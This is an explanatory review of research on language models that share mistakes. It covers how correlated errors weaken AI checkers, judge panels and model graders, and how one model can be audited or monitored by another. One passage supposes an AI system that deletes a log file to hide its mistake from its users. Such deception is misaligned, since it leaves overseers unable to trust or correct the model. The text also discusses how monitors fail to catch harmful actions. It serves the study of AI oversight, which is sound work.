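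Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more on their mistakes. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than if they guessed at random. Mistakes in the answer key could also make better models seem to share more errors. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions and good models give the true answer to them, these questions would make up 3 of every 10 apparent errors for a model that scores 90%, but 3 of every 40 for one that scores 60%.

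Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of functional similarity that allows for accuracy. It compares how often two models agree, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose two models are each right on 70% of questions with four options. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 49% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on $0.3 \times 0.3 / 3 = 3\%$, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.52. If they agree on 70% of the questions, $\kappa$ is $0.18/0.48 \approx 0.38$. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

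Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which are fine-tuned to follow instructions. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

Later studies found shared mistakes in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unknown quantities, and the average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65 once the researchers limited the influence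 of extreme values. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

Models also share mistakes in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast look wrong, but this applies to human forecasters too.

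### Two checkers

Correlated errors matter most when one model is supposed to catch what another misses. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of faults. If each misses a share $p$ and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

With a correlation of 0.6, both checkers miss $0.01 + 0.6 \times 0.09 = 0.064$, or 6.4%, of the faults. The second checker therefore misses 64% of the faults that the first one misses. Adding it reduces the share of missed faults from 10% to 6.4%, rather than to the 1% expected if their errors were uncorrelated.

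Current models can be this strongly correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. This correlation is uncertain because judges this accurate make few errors in 400 cases. Mistakes in the reference answers could also explain part of it. If 2% of those answers were wrong, that alone would produce a correlation of about 0.23 between otherwise independent judges.

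A larger panel helps less than its size suggests. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, their votes contain about as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent judges would be expected to do this less than once.

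People disagreed on many of the questions in this test, and the correct answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation fell to 0.06. Difficulty, at least as measured by human disagreement, therefore explains little of the correlation.

Choosing models from different companies may not make their errors less correlated. Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between the errors of leading models from different companies as between those of three Gemini models. Leading models' errors were much less correlated with those of small open-weight models (0.07). Adding five of the small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than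 the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok (93.3%), so independent judges also need to be accurate enough to be useful.

### Judges that favour similar models

Developers also use models to grade other models' answers, and shared mistakes can bias the grades. If a judge and another model would give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues tested this by treating one model's answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, especially models from the same company or family. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a correct answer as wrong when it contradicts its own.

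Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when they had nine AI judges mark written answers from a range of models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more similar to its own, even after accounting for accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. Using a judge from another company therefore does not guarantee fair grades.

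A different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically for such decisions, and the two tended to make the same errors.

### Whether similar representations explain shared mistakes

Similar representations could cause shared mistakes, as Kim and colleagues suggest, but their study compares only outputs. Overlapping training data could cause both. Researchers could test the link more directly by measuring representational similarity and shared mistakes in the same pairs of models, then changing one of these properties to see whether the other changes.

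*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) studied pairs of models as they played games, such as dividing a sum of money, and developed ideas together. Pairs with more similar representations cooperated more, and their joint ideas were less novel. Representational similarity still predicted cooperation after the researchers accounted for how similar the models' choices were, so it carried some information beyond those choices. But these results are about how models behave together, and they don't show what an untested model will do on its own.

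*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) found that functional and representational similarity rise together, but it compared different languages within the same Qwen3 models. A model that represents English and French sentences similarly tends to answer similarly in both languages, because the same later layers process them. Two separate models have different later layers, so the result may not apply to them.

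### Similar knowledge, different behaviour

Even models that agree about every fact could act differently. A simple picture of a decision shows why. Suppose a system in situation $x$ chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected value:

$$\sum_s P(s \mid x, a)\,U(s).$$

Here $P$ is the probability of outcome $s$ if the system takes the action, and $U$ is how strongly the system favours that outcome. Two systems can have the same $P$ but a different $U$. For example, both might expect that deleting a log file would hide a mistake from their users, but only one favours hiding it and deletes the file. Language models need not calculate anything like this formula, but their knowledge and goals can be separate in the same way.

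The theoretical arguments for a common representation are mostly about prediction, so they concern something like $P$. Developers shape a model's dispositions (its tendencies to act in certain ways) largely through fine-tuning, and they can choose different targets even for the same pretrained model.

Usama and Chang's study, which tested some models with and without instruction tuning, contains a mild example. Llama-3.2-3B solved 36% of the problems without tuning and 64% with it, while Qwen-2.5-3B fell from 63% to 56%. The researchers attribute some untuned models' low scores to not answering in the required form. Tuning may therefore have changed the format of the models' answers more than their ability to solve the problems.

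An overall similarity score can easily miss a change in behaviour. Gupta and colleagues compared fine-tuned versions of one Llama model and found a CKA above 0.99 between them, but even models this similar can have small differences that later layers could turn into different actions. A change could also appear only in rare cases. If fine-tuning makes a model misbehave in one situation in a million, a test on 10,000 random inputs has only about a 1% chance of including such a situation.

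The same limit applies to the natural abstraction hypothesis. A model may have an accurate concept of what people want without being disposed to act on it, just as a fraudster needs to understand what people want but doesn't aim to provide it. The concept would still be useful to researchers, who could look for it and try to make the model's behaviour depend on it, but they would have to check that this worked.

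Many models may still share some dispositions, since developers often use similar fine-tuning methods and sometimes train their models on other models' outputs. But a change in training could remove this similarity, even if the models' knowledge stayed the same.

### Auditing one model on behalf of others

Most evidence about similar representations comes from open-weight models, but studies of shared mistakes also include closed models, because researchers need only the models' answers. These studies provide direct evidence that leading commercial models share mistakes, but outsiders can't check whether the models' internal representations are equally alike. A developer could make that comparison itself or give auditors the access to do so.

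Suppose an auditor has tested model A but not model B, and that, as with the two checkers, each model fails on 10% of test prompts and their failures have a correlation of 0.6. B then fails on 64% of the prompts that A fails, but on only 4% of those that A passes. A's failures would be good first tests for B, because B is 16 times as likely to fail on them as on prompts that A passed.

A's successes would be much less reassuring. B would fail 4% of the prompts that A passes, which is 3.6% of all prompts and more than a third of B's failures. An auditor who relied only on A's results would miss all of these failures. The auditor would also have to test both models on some of the same prompts to learn the correlation, and a correlation measured on ordinary questions may not hold for dangerous requests or long tasks.

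Findings about A's internal features, such as a direction for deception, also have to be checked in B. Even if the direction still detects deception in B, researchers who want to use it to control B need to test whether changing B's activations along it changes what B does.

Each model needs new tests of its dispositions after its final fine-tuning, even when an earlier version passed. If a developer wants to use A to monitor B, the most useful measurement is how often A misses the harmful actions that B actually takes. Auditors can estimate this by planting known faults or by having people label a sample of B's actions, and neither method requires the two models to have similar representations.
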